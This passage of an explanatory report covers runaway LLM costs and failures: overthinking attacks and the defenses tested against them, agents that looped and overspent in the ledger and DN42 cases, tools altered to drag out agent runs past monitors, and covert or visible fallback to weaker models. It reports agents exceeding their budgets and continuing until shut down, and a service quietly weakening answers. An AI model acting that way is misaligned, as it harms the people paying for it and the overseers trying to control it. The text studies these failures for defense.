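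OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August, which it said drew on thousands of real security incidents. Unbounded consumption, which was tenth in 2025, is now sixth in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A developer's blog post by jj900314 (2026), *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption*, says that the new entry lists the abuse of very long inputs as a risk. The category also covers theft and high bills, so its rise is not specific evidence about prompts that cause overthinking.

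Miao and colleagues tried a range of limits on their test server, again with 10% hostile traffic. The hostile requests came from 20 accounts.

| Defense | Requests in progress | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22 | 79 |
| Attack without a defense | 17.4 | 40 | 60 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30 | 71 |
| Limits on requests and tokens per minute | 16.4 | 43 | 56 |
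| Spending cap for a single account | 13.2 | 33 | 65 |
| Priority based on an account's history | 15.6 | 27 | 56 |
| Ten-minute block after three long replies | 7.4 | 37 | 60 |
| Filter for improbable prompts | 11.0 | 39 | 59 |
| Loop detector | 9.1 | 40 | 59 |
| Second model that looks for overthinking | 6.2 | 31 | 68 |
| Stopping suspicious replies early | 26.0 | 68 | 44 |

Small differences in this table probably mean little. Stopping replies early appears to have made the attack worse, and the researchers say this is because further hostile requests took up the freed capacity. But requests arrived at the same rate in every run, so ending some of them sooner should have left fewer in progress. The loop detector flagged only ten replies and led to three blocked accounts, yet the number of requests in progress fell by almost half. Both results suggest that the runs differed for reasons other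 than the defense.

#### Output caps

An output cap was among the most effective measures. It is also the simplest, because it works whether the cause is an attack, a loop or a forgotten number. Halving the cap cuts the longest replies' total memory use over time to about a quarter.

Limiting the length of replies hurts people with hard problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 5,980 tokens for ordinary tasks in the programming test, so a cap of 8,192 would probably cut off many legitimate replies. If a reasoning model reaches the cap before it has written its answer, the user has waited, and perhaps paid, for nothing. In the attacks on the small DeepSeek model, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because replies hit the limit before they reached a valid answer.

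A cap on reply length does less harm when it fits the task. A program that sorts emails into five folders can limit replies to 50 tokens and lose nothing, but a general chatbot has no single sensible limit. The software should at least report that it cut the reply off, so the user doesn't mistake a fragment for a complete answer.

#### Limits by token

Many services limit the number of requests a user can send per minute. This makes little sense when some requests take far more computation than others. With a limit of 20 requests, a user can make the small DeepSeek model generate about 8,500 tokens with ordinary requests, or about 267,000 with the crafted ones.

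Miao and colleagues therefore combined such a limit with one of 10,000 tokens per minute, but this still made almost no difference. Each hostile account sent few requests, and a single long reply could hardly exceed the token limit, since a server that writes 79 tokens per second produces only about 4,700 in a minute. A limit over a day or a month would catch more, because slow but steady use adds up. The spending cap in the table, which works this way, allowed each account about 100,000 output tokens. It helped somewhat when the attack came from one account, but much less when several accounts shared the load.

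Longer limits also affect honest heavy users. Usage records don't distinguish a researcher who needs 100,000 tokens for one difficult proof from someone who wastes 100,000. Charging by the token is fairer to the provider, but customers may then pay for extra tokens when the model fails to stop, as with questions that lack a necessary premise.

#### Fair scheduling

A provider can also decide whose requests to run first. In the test, the server gave priority to older accounts with a record of short replies and no violations. The wait for the first token fell from 40 milliseconds to 27, close to normal. The hostile requests still ran eventually, so the number of requests in progress hardly changed, and replies didn't run any faster once they had started.

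This protects most users from the worst delays without rejecting any requests. But new customers and people with long jobs wait longest, even though they have done nothing wrong. An attacker could also behave well for a while to earn a better place.

#### Detection

A filter can reject a prompt before the model does any work on it. Miao and colleagues used one that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and it reduced the load by about a third. This filter works against prompts that look like gibberish, but 99.8% of the natural-looking prompts that Liu and colleagues tested passed their input checks, and 98.4% also passed a stricter check of the prompt and reply together. An honest user who pastes in a damaged file or writes in a rare language might be more likely to set off such a filter than a careful attacker.

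The difference between drift and overthinking matters for detectors that examine the output. The loop detector looked for repeated phrases and for text that a compression program could shrink to a tenth of its size. It caught fewer than 5% of the hostile replies, because the model kept returning to the same ideas in new words. A second language model, asked to judge whether the reasoning was excessive, missed up to 65.6% of them. Both detectors could check a reply only after it was complete, when the server had typically produced 10,000 to 15,000 tokens.

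False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are hostile, and a detector catches 34 of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones, or 999 requests. About 97% of its alarms will be false. On the test server, three flagged replies led to a ten-minute ban. A related rule blocked an address after three consecutive replies of more than 5,000 tokens, and it would often have blocked people giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordinary programming tasks.

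#### Training and instructions for brevity

The remaining option is to make the model waste less computation. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that reward a model during training for staying within a budget, stop it once it is certain enough of its answer, or give it more tokens for harder questions. Researchers developed most of these methods to save money on ordinary requests, and few have tested them against hostile ones. A method that estimates difficulty from the question may well give a crafted question a large budget.

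Miao and colleagues tested two ways of telling the small DeepSeek model to reason briefly. On grade-school problems, these shortened replies to the crafted requests by 41% and 62%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.4% to 25.3% and 34.6%, respectively. Another method, which monitors the output and makes the end token more likely, halved the length and left accuracy at 55.9%. These figures come from attacked requests, so they do not measure how brevity affects accuracy on normal ones, but they suggest that some shorter replies are unfinished.

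When the researchers made the model's choices more random by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the average reply to a crafted request shrank from 13,346 tokens to 8,356, and accuracy rose slightly to 74.4%. As with loops, a random choice sometimes gets the model to move on. The shorter replies were still about 20 times the normal length.

When a question is missing a premise, brevity and accuracy don't conflict. Asking how many muffins Tom bought takes about ten tokens and is the most useful reply. Developers could train for this by including problems that have no answer and rewarding the model for pointing out what is missing. That would save computing when users leave out information by mistake. It should also weaken attacks that rely on unanswerable questions, though not attacks that use long, hard questions that do have answers.

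## Agents that loop and overspend

An output cap ends a runaway reply, but it doesn't stop the model from starting another. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a program that rents servers, and reading their results. Each reply can be short and end normally while the agent repeats the same useless step thousands of times.

### The agent cycle

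An agent's software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model makes a plan and writes a tool call, which names a tool and the details it needs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to a record of the work so far. The model reads the record and either calls another tool or writes a final answer, which ends the cycle. Cross (2026) estimates in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that an agent might run the model 5 to 20 times for a task, compared with once for a chatbot.

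An agent can receive a bad input in the user's request or later, when a tool returns a damaged record, an outdated page or an error message. The model may also misread a good result, and its mistaken note then becomes an input to every later step. In a chat, a person sees each strange reply and can correct it, but an agent's output usually goes straight back into the model.

A token limit on each reply is also only a weak limit on the whole task. If each reply can have at most *M* tokens, *n* steps can produce up to *n* × *M* tokens. With the cap of 16,384 tokens that Miao and colleagues used, 100 steps could produce about 1.6 million tokens.

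### How cost grows with the number of steps

The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software normally sends it the whole record each time. If every step adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second and so on. Over *n* steps it reads

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads the full history every time, it reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 5.05 million over 100 steps, about 92 times as many.

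Caching makes this cheaper. A provider can keep the keys and values it has computed for a text and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text, and it usually charges less for the reused tokens. The table assumes a price of $5 per million tokens, a tenth of that for reused ones, and 1,000 new tokens per step, and it leaves out the cost of writing.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
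|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| 100 | 5.05 million | $25.25 | $2.98 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 million | $2,502.50 | $254.75 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest run by about 90%, but it doesn't change how the cost grows. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 still multiplies the bill by 86. The saving is lost if the agent pauses long enough for the provider to delete the cache. It is also lost if the software changes something near the start of the record, such as a timestamp, because everything after the change has to be computed again.

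Summarizing older steps slows the growth in tokens read. If the software uses summaries to keep the record below 50,000 tokens, the agent reads at most 50 million tokens over 1,000 steps, and each step costs about the same once the record nears that limit. But if a summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may well repeat it.

### A null value in a ledger

The best-known runaway agent of 2026 ran up a $50,000 cloud bill at a global financial-services company. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

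The company had an agent that looked for anomalies in its accounting ledger and reconciled them. The agent had permission to read and change the company's internal billing databases directly. One day it came to a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks a missing entry in a database). It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed.

The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction. Although nobody had attacked it, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

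These figures work out to more than four calls per second at roughly $3.33 each. At $5 per million tokens, $3.33 pays for reading about 670,000 tokens, so an agent rereading a very long record could plausibly spend that much per call. But such calls could hardly run at four per second if each had to wait for the one before. The agent was probably running many calls at once or paying for services other than the model.

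In the terms used for dependable systems, the formatting tool's failure was evidently signaled. The agent received the signal and tried again, but the signal did not reach anyone who could have looked at the record. MYCIN also repeated its question when it could not match an answer, but a physician had to type a reply each time and would have given up long before 15,000 attempts.

A test with a deliberately damaged record, which engineers have long used to check software, might well have exposed the problem. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it because there was no adversary, which may be true of tests that imitate hackers.

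### Servers for a hobby network

In May 2026 a hobbyist asked an agent to scan DN42, a network enthusiasts run for fun. According to Cross, a rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent instead planned a scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failures. It rented five large servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. About a day later the owner noticed a bill of $6,531.30 and shut the agent down.

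The oversized plan explains only part of the bill. Five servers running for 24 hours would each have had to cost about $54 per hour to reach that total, far more than such machines normally cost. By the owner's account, most of the money went on duplicates. The agent ran into errors while setting up the servers and kept submitting the same setup file, and each attempt created more servers and more of the equipment that distributes traffic among them. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the owner asked the DN42 community for donations.

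Members of the network noticed the heavy traffic but had no control over the agent. They tried to distract it or fill up its record with useless text, but it carried on until its owner turned it off. Cross writes that the agent "resisted shutdown", which overstates the events described.

Neither this case nor the ledger case involved an attacker. In both, the agent had access to something expensive, hit an error that retrying could not fix, and had no limit on retries. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for agents, and its count can't show how common the problem is unless we also know how many agents are running.

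The owner concluded that the next attempt needed a better agent. Cross disagrees because a more capable agent with the same unlimited access is a larger risk. A better agent would be more likely to pick a small server and notice the duplicates, so this kind of accident would be rarer. But the possible loss from an accident would be just as large, because only a limit outside the agent affects that.

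### Correct answers at hundreds of times the cost

The ledger agent and the DN42 agent drew attention because they disrupted other people's work or produced a shocking bill. An agent can also waste a lot and still finish its task correctly. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Max Tokens* by altering tools to prolong their exchanges with the agent before returning the normal result. They ran six language models on two collections of tasks, in a simulator where the tools could not affect anything real.

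The table shows some of the results. Its last column counts only long exchanges in which the agent still completed the task, so it may slightly understate how often the agents succeeded.

| Model and task collection | Tokens written, normal tool | Tokens written, altered tool | Increase | Tasks completed, normal tool | Long runs with task completed, altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8% | 78.2% |
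| Llama-DeepSeek 70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The headline ratio of 658 comes from the combination that wrote the fewest tokens with the altered tool. The altered tool added between about 57,000 and 89,000 tokens in every case, and this number is again a better guide to the cost than the ratio.

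Success rates fell by 2 to 19 percentage points, but most users would still have received a correct answer. Checking only that answer would not have revealed that the work used 100 to 560 times the usual energy. Ordinary requests running on the same machine slowed to about half their normal speed.

Automatic monitors did little better than checking the answer. The researchers asked the models whether their own behavior looked suspicious, and had two safety models review the full record of each run. Each model flagged fewer than 3% of the drawn-out runs. Safety models of this kind are meant to detect harmful content, and the runs contained none. Each step also looked necessary for using the tool.

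The tasks involved one tool and one request, so longer jobs in real systems might turn out differently. But a tool built in good faith could cause similar waste if it is badly designed. Suppose a search tool returns 1,000 results ten at a time. An agent that needs all of them takes 100 steps when one might have been enough. If each page adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads the earlier pages at every step, it reads 5.05 million tokens to collect 100,000 tokens of results.

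### Small mistakes in long jobs

Agents can fail at a job simply because it is long. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. They chose the task because each part is very simple, so any failure would come from having to keep going for a long time. The models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. They released Vending-Bench 2 later that year, and *CEO-Bench* (2026) also tests agents on long-running business tasks.

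An agent can fail at a long job even when each step is simple. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A human shopkeeper also makes mistakes, but notices most of them. If the agent corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing without an uncorrected one would rise to 90%. On long jobs, recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them.

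It is hard for an agent to recover from a mistake that has become part of its record. Suppose a supplier writes that an order will arrive on Tuesday, and the agent wrongly notes that the order has already arrived. When the agent tries to fill the machine, the tool reports no stock. If the agent trusts its note, it might conclude that somebody has stolen the goods, complain to the supplier and order more. Each step is reasonable if the note is right, and each adds text to the record that is based on the note. The agent could find the error by checking the supplier's message, but it would first have to doubt its own note.

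### Retry limits

Repeating a failed step is often sensible, because a service may be busy for a moment and work on the second attempt. It is hard to tell such a temporary fault from a lasting one, like a corrupted record, but repeated failure is good evidence that the fault is lasting.

Suppose 1% of records are corrupt and can never be formatted, and the tool fails at random 10% of the time on sound records. Suppose also that a successful correction is worth $10 to the company and each attempt costs $3.33, the average price of a call in the ledger case.

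| Failures so far | Chance that the record is corrupt | Chance that the next attempt works | Average value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 89% | $8.91 |
| 1 | 9% | 82% | $8.17 |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | $4.48 |
| 3 | 91% | 8% | $0.81 |

Only the first three attempts are worth making. The exact number depends on the assumptions, but when temporary faults are fairly rare, a few failures are usually enough to show that the fault will last. The 15,000 attempts in the ledger case are thousands of times more than any plausible version of this calculation would justify.

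Retry limits multiply when each layer of software has its own. If an agent tries a tool three times, the tool queries its database three times per call, and the database software tries the network three times per query, one faulty record causes 27 network attempts. A limit that counts only identical calls also fails when the agent changes a detail each time. It is safer to count all attempts at the same goal, such as fixing record 4,017, however the agent words them.

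Some steps do damage if they are repeated even once. If a request to rent a server fails halfway, the server may already exist, and a second request would then create another. Engineers try to make such requests *idempotent*, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. For example, the agent can attach a unique name to the server it wants, and the cloud service can reject requests for a second server with that name. With this protection, the DN42 agent could have resubmitted its setup file repeatedly without creating duplicates.

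### Spending ceilings

A spending ceiling works whatever the cause of the overspending, while a retry limit helps only with failures that someone has thought to count. Churchill recommends checking the ceiling before every action that costs money. If the next call would take the total over the limit, the software refuses it, halts the agent and alerts a person. At the average rate in the ledger case, a ceiling of $500 would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds.

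Many companies rely on alerts instead, and these can arrive too late. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS logs an action such as starting a server within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. An alert based on the billing data could not have stopped an agent that spent $50,000 in an hour. An alert based on the log would have come much sooner, but even with a five-minute delay, the company would have lost about $4,000 before anyone could react.

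The software also has to count calls that are still running. Suppose $10 of the budget remains and the agent starts 50 calls at once. If each check counts only what the agent has already spent, all 50 calls pass and the agent spends about $167. The software can prevent this by setting aside the maximum price of each call before it starts.

A prepaid balance doesn't limit spending if it refills automatically. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive who paid for AI coding sessions from a balance set to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out, which kept charging his card until he noticed the total. Free access can be worse, because no bill arrives. The Stack reports that attackers used $600,000 worth of model credits belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after a researcher accidentally exposed an access key. METR had not been paying for the credits, so it had no natural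 spending limit. It had also grown used to error messages about high usage, many of them spurious, so the messages no longer worked as warnings.

A spending limit, like a cap on reply length, has to fit the task. A research agent may need $5 for one question and $500 for another, and a limit high enough for the second does little to prevent overspending on the first. One compromise is to give the agent a small budget and let it ask a person for more.

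A limit also gives no warning of a problem while the agent stays below it. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues limited the tokens or tool calls in each session, the drawn-out exchanges tended to use up whatever the limit allowed, and most models still finished their tasks. If a task normally takes 260 tokens and the limit is 10,000, the provider can pay for almost 40 times as many tokens as necessary on every task without triggering the limit.

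### Detecting a loop

Catching waste below the ceiling requires knowing what normal work looks like. The simplest detector flags repeated tool calls that produce the same error. It would probably have caught the DN42 agent, which kept submitting the same setup file. It might have missed the ledger agent if that agent varied its corrections, just as detectors of repeated phrases miss a model that repeats an idea in new words.

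Where the task allows it, measuring progress is a more reliable way to detect loops than looking for repeated calls. A ledger agent should reduce the number of unreconciled records, so 50 calls without a change in that number are suspicious even if all 50 are different. Open-ended research has no such number to track, and some legitimate work looks like a loop. For example, an agent that checks once a minute whether a two-hour calculation has finished will get the same answer about 120 times.

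Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* of March 2026, an earlier edition of the report on the ledger case, advises security teams to watch for illogical sequences of tool calls and for sudden jumps in the ratio of tokens read to tokens written. That ratio also rises in a healthy agent run as the record grows, so teams have to compare it with the ratio in other runs at the same step.

### Handing over to a person

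When the agent reaches a limit, someone has to decide what happens next. A useful message includes the record the agent was working on, what it tried, and what it has already changed. If the message is only "Task failed", that person has to reconstruct an hour of work from the logs.

People can handle only so many of these messages. If an agent processes 1,000 records a day and refers 2% of them to an accountant, the accountant can review those 20 cases properly. At 30% there are 300, and the accountant will probably start approving them unread. The threshold for asking a person therefore involves the same trade-off as a voice assistant's threshold for refusing a request.

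Churchill also recommends giving the agent less authority. An agent that can only propose corrections, which a person or a second program then applies, may still waste money in a loop, but it cannot disrupt live transactions. This arrangement delays every correction, including the many good ones.

### Stopping or continuing with less

An agent that cannot complete a step doesn't always have to stop. The ledger agent could have set aside the corrupted record, reconciled the others and listed the one it had skipped. This is graceful degradation with a warning, and it works well when the parts of a job are independent. If the task is to confirm that the whole ledger balances, one missing record can make the total wrong, and the agent should report that it could not confirm the balance. The warning also has to stay with the result, because if another agent passes on only the total, the partial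 answer becomes a silent failure.

Stopping is generally safer when later steps build on the failed one or the agent's actions are hard to undo. An agent that has misread a delivery date does less harm by waiting than by placing orders. Stopping is also safer when nobody knows why the step failed, because a reduced mode may depend on the same faulty data.

But stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage. If it has taken money out of one account and not yet added it to another, stopping it leaves the balances wrong. Databases can prevent this by applying a group of changes all together or not at all. Stopping an agent also may not stop its spending, since rented servers keep running and costing money until someone turns them off. A limit on an agent that rents equipment therefore needs a cleanup step, with enough of the budget held back to pay for it.

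When an agent's service prevents harm, running it in a reduced form is better than stopping it. Suppose an agent checks the temperature of a hospital's vaccine refrigerators every minute and has nearly used up its budget for the day. If it stops, a refrigerator could fail overnight without anyone noticing. Checking every ten minutes costs a tenth as much and would still catch most failures in time, provided the staff know about the change. If the agent can only read temperatures and send alerts, the worst it can do is raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. Reduced operation would be much riskier if the agent could also switch the refrigerators off.

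## Fallbacks in the services around models

Companies that run chatbots also have to decide in advance, for millions of requests, whether the system should stop or continue with less. Much of that decision is built into the software around the model. When someone asks a chatbot to summarize a document, the app combines the request with the file, earlier messages and the company's instructions. A filter checks this text for forbidden material, and a router picks a model and a machine with room for the request. After the model replies, an output parser sorts the result into text for the screen, tool calls and error codes.

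The filter may be a neural network, but programmers write much of the other code around the model by hand. That code is more like MYCIN than like the model, and it fails in the ways older programs did.

### Forbidden names

In late 2024, the ChatGPT app displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat when a user typed certain names, 404 Media reported. These included "David Mayer" and the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The same thing happened when a user spelled "David Mayer" backward and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. That prompt did not contain the name, so some part of the service was probably checking the reply as well.

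Willison (2024) notes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that the block did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to reach its models, so the block was in the ChatGPT app and not in the model. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had invented lurid stories about. If those complaints prompted the block, OpenAI had used a hand-written rule to make ChatGPT stop abruptly instead of inventing claims about these people with no sign of error.

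A rule that matches the letters in "David Mayer" applies to everyone with that name. According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2024), a teacher with a student of that name could not get help sorting a class list, and a listed name in the text of a web page might keep ChatGPT from processing the page. OpenAI soon fixed the error for "David Mayer", but The Independent found that five other names still produced it.

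Users were told that something had gone wrong but not that a rule had stopped the reply, and several discussion threads filled up with conspiracy theories about who David Mayer was. MYCIN gave users more help by following its "unrecognized response" with some sample answers.

### A bad pattern and an empty reply

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed form, such as a date with the year first. A developer can describe the form with a regular expression, a compact pattern for text, and the software that runs the model then allows only tokens that fit the pattern.

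vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, once handled this step badly. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an invalid regular expression crashed the server in versions from 0.8.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. The entry rates the flaw as medium in severity, at 6.5 out of 10, and mentions a similar one that involved another way of describing a format. Version 0.9.0 fixed it.

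Rejecting the pattern with an error message would have affected only one developer's request, whereas a crash can interrupt every reply the server is writing at the time. The fault was in ordinary code that didn't allow for a malformed input, so training the model differently could not have prevented the crash.

A developer's own code can mishandle a model's refusal. When a safety filter on one of Anthropic's models declines a request, the API returns the standard web code for success, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The reply may be empty, and a separate field gives the reason for stopping as "refusal". A program that checks only for error codes will treat this as a finished answer. If it is sorting customers' emails, it might file one under a blank heading without reporting the refusal that Anthropic's service had signaled. A filter can also stop a reply halfway, in which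 case the developer is supposed to discard the fragment.

### Switching to a weaker model

A service can also pass a declined request to another model. Anthropic made this a central feature of Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. The model was good enough at cybersecurity and biology to help people do serious harm, so Anthropic had separate classifiers check requests to it. When the classifiers flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal. It tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

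*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard that at first had the model give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document and expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the company apologized and made the safeguard visible.

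The harm to trust was greater than the small percentage suggests. A researcher who got a poor answer on such a subject could not tell whether the question was too hard for Fable or the service had weakened the answer, so even people whose answers were never weakened had reason to doubt them. A visible switch avoids this, but it also shows people with bad intentions which requests to reword.

An average can also hide which users are affected most. If 4% of users are biologists who lose Fable in every session and everyone else loses it in 1% of sessions, the overall rate is still just under 5%. The published tests suggest a similarly uneven spread. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. The rate was only 2% on a test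 of office work.

### Whose score is it?

The switches left testers unsure what they were measuring. Suppose a share *f* of the questions goes to the weaker model, the strong model gets a fraction *a* of its own questions right, and the weaker one gets a fraction *b* of the rest right. The combined service then scores

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*.

If a tester counts every declined question as a failure, the score falls by *fb*, the weaker model's contribution, to (1 − *f*)*a*.

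According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Artificial Analysis published the blended score, while the testing company Vals AI published both kinds of score.

| Test by Vals AI | Opus 4.8 answers declined questions | Declined questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

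On the science test, the difference is about 37.6 percentage points. Since *b* can't be more than 1, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least about 37.6% of the questions. Fable's second place on that test therefore depended largely on Opus 4.8's answers. The choice of method hardly affected the overall index.

The first number measures how good the answers are for someone who uses Anthropic's apps, and the second applies to a developer who has not set up a fallback. Neither measures what Fable could do without its safeguards.

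Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, instead separated the tasks by which model had worked on them. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that involved a switch to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of switching. Sorting the tasks also required searching the logs, because Anthropic's programming tool recorded each switch there and not in the answer. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, now records which model wrote each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

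### How the switch works in Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept the arrangement in Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that Opus 5 now also receives a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI, the subject of the earlier hidden limits. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model.

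The app shows the user a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. After that, the classifiers may flag the conversation again because the original request is still in it. Users who prefer no answer to a weaker one can turn off switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the chat.

An odd input can cause this fallback without the user's knowledge. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a paragraph in an attachment the user has never read may trigger a switch away from Fable.

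Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. With a fallback, the response names the model that answered and normally contains a marker where one model took over from another. On later turns, the API may send the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour to avoid another predictable refusal. Those replies still name the correct model but contain no marker, because no model declined them, so a developer who checks only for the marker will mistake them for Fable's work.

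Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in the Intelligence Index with Fable 5.1 in September. This can't be compared directly with the 8% figure for Fable 5, which counts tasks rather than tokens. Artificial Analysis labels its newer results for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback". The leading net score on AA-Omniscience, for example, is the combined result of Fable and its fallback models.

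### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

A service can also get worse by accident. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated, and many suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money. The company traced the complaints to three separate bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes.

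The first bug, a routing error, sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected few requests at first, but in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, which corrupted the choice of tokens and put odd characters or broken code into some replies. The third bug was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a particular chip. This bug disrupted the step that finds the most probable next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

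According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the first of these problems lasted from August 5 to September 4, and detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch them right away.

Ordinary monitoring is poorly suited to this kind of fault because it counts crashes, error codes and slow replies, and a reply with a worse choice of words can arrive on time without an error. Regular quality tests may not help much either. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a bug lowers this to 70% for 16% of requests, the share affected in the worst hour. The average falls by 1.6 points, to 78.4%. That drop would not stand out on a test of 500 questions, where chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points.

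Three overlapping bugs made the pattern harder to see. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different machines, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. The programmer Mike Hearn criticized the company for relying on broad quality tests and lacking a small automatic test of the faulty compiler step. Such a test checks one component directly, so its result isn't averaged with unaffected traffic.

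### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

It happened again within a year in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes made in March and April 2026. One deliberately reduced how long the models reasoned by default, and the other two caused unintended damage.

On March 26, engineers tried to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make strange choices of tools. The deletions also stopped caching from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their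 allowances unusually fast.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had once gone idle. Staff often used a different version of the tool from the public one, and even when they tested public versions, an unrelated display change hid the bug in most of their sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

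Then, on April 16, Anthropic added an instruction telling the models to keep their messages very short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. The company ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints. Scores fell by 3% on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

Fortune (2026) reports that some customers had canceled their subscriptions by then, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Several users felt that Anthropic had denied a problem they could plainly see. Anthropic said its staff could not at first reproduce the problem or distinguish the complaints from normal user feedback.

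### Gray failure

In *Gray Failure*, a 2017 paper on cloud services, Peng Huang and colleagues used the term *gray failure* for faults that a system's users notice but its failure detectors miss. They attributed these faults to *differential observability*, a difference between what users experience and what the detectors measure.

Suppose a monitoring program contacts a route planner's server every ten seconds and waits for the reply "OK". If the server has loaded a damaged map, it will still reply "OK", and drivers will get wrong routes. Automatic repair doesn't help, because it starts only when the monitoring program reports a failure. In the dependability taxonomy's terms, the checking mechanism has missed the failure, and people outside the system have to signal it.

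Both of Anthropic's episodes fit this description. The obvious remedy is to monitor the service as users experience it. After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring of quality. After the second, it promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. These measures will still miss some problems, because customers bring tasks that no test includes. Users' complaints are noisy, but they can help detect those problems.

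### The case against fallbacks

Fallbacks can contain hidden faults, as Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues in *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems*, an essay in the Amazon Builders' Library. A fallback that rarely runs gets little testing, so its bugs go unnoticed. It then runs for the first time in months during an emergency, when conditions are unusual and the staff are busy. It may also move the work to a component that was not built to handle it.

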